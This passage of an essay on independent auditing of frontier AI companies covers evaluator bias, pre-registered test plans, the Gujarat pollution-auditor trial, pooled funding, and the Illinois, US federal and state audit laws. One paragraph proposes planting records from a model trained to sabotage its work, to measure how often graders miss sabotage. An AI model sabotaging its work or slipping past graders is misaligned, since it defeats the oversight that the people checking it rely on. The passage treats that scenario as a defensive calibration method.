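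That is more than the cash part of the pay package the commenter described, but well below the total, so candidates might still be choosing equity over METR. Barnes described the problem as one of talent, not money, and other evidence supports her. In Irwin (2026), *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, the law professor Kevin Frazier explains that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions an AI auditor has to ask. An AI company that paid its own evaluators in cash would be recruiting from the same small group, but it could offer them full access to its models, which METR can't always do.

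### Committing to a method before the results arrive

Cash pay would leave the biases from attachment, career and colleagues in place, but some remedies work whatever the source of the bias.

The mock lawsuits suggested that people read evidence more fairly before they know which side they are on. An employee already knows who employs her, but she can still decide how to interpret a test before she sees the result. The company could have her write down in advance how many times she will run the test, what score would alarm her and which runs will count. It could also ask for her estimate of the risk before telling her the launch date.

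A written plan would stop the evaluator in the earlier example from rerunning only the alarming tests, which led her to clear a dangerous model 36 per cent of the time. If she had to run the test twice and treat an alarm on either run as a reason for concern, she would clear a dangerous model only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). She would also raise more false alarms about safe models, so the company would need to decide in advance how to follow them up.

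Hiding a model's name from the people who grade its behaviour, as in a blinded clinical trial, would not remove their general optimism, but the company could measure that optimism by mixing in records with known answers. If it added 20 records from a model deliberately trained to sabotage its work, and the graders noticed the sabotage in 12, readers of their report could allow for a 40 per cent miss rate. The planted cases would have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, which the company can't be sure of.

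In August, AVERI ran what it called a "double-blind" test of a Google model. According to MINT Lab, the method hid AVERI's questions from Google, and hid the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from AVERI. Hiding the questions stops a developer from preparing its model for them. But AVERI still knew whose model it was grading, so the method wouldn't have corrected any preference AVERI had about the answer.

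### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most informative field trial of auditing reforms took place at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to choose and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

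Auditors under the old system seem to have invented many of their readings. Plants that reported what they paid for an audit had paid 24,000 rupees on average, or about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the legal limit for fine particles from boilers. When independent engineers took the same measurement at the same plants, 59 per cent were over. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

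The trial covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for the new system. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

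Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups. The table gives the share of all pollution readings within the legal limit. The auditors' figures and the rechecks under the new system are approximate because they are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks | Gap |
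|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but for boiler particles, 39 per cent of auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the rechecks.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, the new one still produced higher pollution readings, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest people joining it. The plants also responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of that drop came from the dirtiest plants.

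The trial can't show how much of this came from pay, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Pay itself changed in several ways, since it came from a different source, nearly doubled and no longer depended on pleasing the plant. The extra money alone probably didn't persuade auditors to measure properly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the average payment rose by only 21,000.

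They also think that the parts depended on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor. Without random assignment, an auditor might risk a recheck to keep a reputation for leniency, which would win her more clients. Reports became more accurate when the accuracy bonus began, but every auditor in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the rest. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each.

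Gujarat's auditors were paid in cash and had no reported shares in the plants, yet they invented readings. Cash pay therefore doesn't protect against bias when the person being judged chooses the judge and can decline to rehire her. An evaluator inside an AI company is in a similar position because her employer decides whether she keeps her job.

The trial mostly concerned misreporting. An auditor who writes down a number without taking a sample knows what she is doing, and she can stop when lying becomes risky. Duflo and colleagues mention Bazerman and others' argument that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Their result shows that better incentives can overcome such ties when there is a physical quantity to measure. We can infer much less from it about a judge who sincerely reads ambiguous evidence in her company's favour.

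### Copying the rechecks and the bonus

The random rechecks would be the easiest part of the trial for AI companies to copy. A second team could rerun a fifth of an evaluator's tests without telling her which ones. If she had slanted three results, the team would have a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of rechecking at least one of them. Rechecks would work for test scores but not for judgments about the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can rerun.

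Pay for accuracy has the same limit, since it can reward only predictions the company can soon check. For rarer dangers, one commenter on Scholl's proposal suggested paying evaluators nothing until strong evidence proved them right, and then awarding them a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude capable people who had no other income, and that whoever supported the evaluators in the meantime could influence them. A prize for proving that a model is dangerous would also give evaluators a reason to hope it is dangerous.

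### Letting the developer pay but not choose

Outside judges on fixed terms could reduce several biases, because they haven't built the model, don't need a promotion from its developer and would leave before they grew close to its staff. But in Gujarat, auditors gave false reports even though a firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certificates. They probably did so because they could always look for another client. An AI evaluator near the end of her term might likewise hope for a job at the company she is judging, so fixed terms would need to come with a temporary ban on working there afterwards.

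Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The developer would pay for the audit and someone else would choose the auditor, as in Gujarat. At present, AI companies choose their own auditors.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each company pay into a common fund. The contribution might be 0.05 per cent of what the company invests in developing general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would also rotate between companies after a set period.

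Paying assessors from a common fund supported by AI companies would remove an assessor's reason to please any one company, but not her reason to please the industry. She could criticise one developer's safeguards without worrying about her income. But if she concluded that all frontier models were too dangerous to build, every contributor would suffer, and the companies could stop paying into the fund unless a law required them to continue. The people in charge of the fund would therefore matter as much as the source of its money.

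The fund wouldn't automatically deal with equity either. Koivula and Tlaie warn that some assessors will come from AI companies and still own shares they can't yet sell. A strict ban would exclude these people, and there are few others to replace them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, enough to make random assignment meaningful. AI has only a handful of comparable organisations, and they are small. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

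### What the rules require of AI auditors

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, is the first American law that makes frontier AI companies hire outside auditors. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will need an audit every year.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer may pay for the audit, but no payment may depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same rules and adds that the developer hires the auditor. This is close to the old system in Gujarat. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor can still hope that a friendly report will get her hired again next year.

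Lawmakers also argued about who could be an auditor. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that an early version of the bill would let his next-door neighbour be one, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Later amendments clarified who may carry out an audit, and the final law requires auditors to show competence in frontier model safety.

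The audit checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good. If the framework lets shareholders judge the risk of the company's models, an honest auditor could still find that the company had fully complied. The Illinois rule on financial interests, like Anthropic's policy and the European code, applies to outsiders and does not restrict the equity held by the company's own risk judges.

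Other proposals would require more of auditors. Irwin reported in November that a Massachusetts bill would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. The federal FRONTIER Act would make auditors assess whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, but it is unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends. New York's RAISE Act originally required an outside audit, but lawmakers dropped that requirement before the governor signed the act.

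President Trump's accord with large AI companies, which he presented in September 2026, is voluntary. CNBC reported that it encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and that who should fund these evaluators was still undecided. A company could follow that wording while choosing its own auditor, paying it directly and replacing it the next year.
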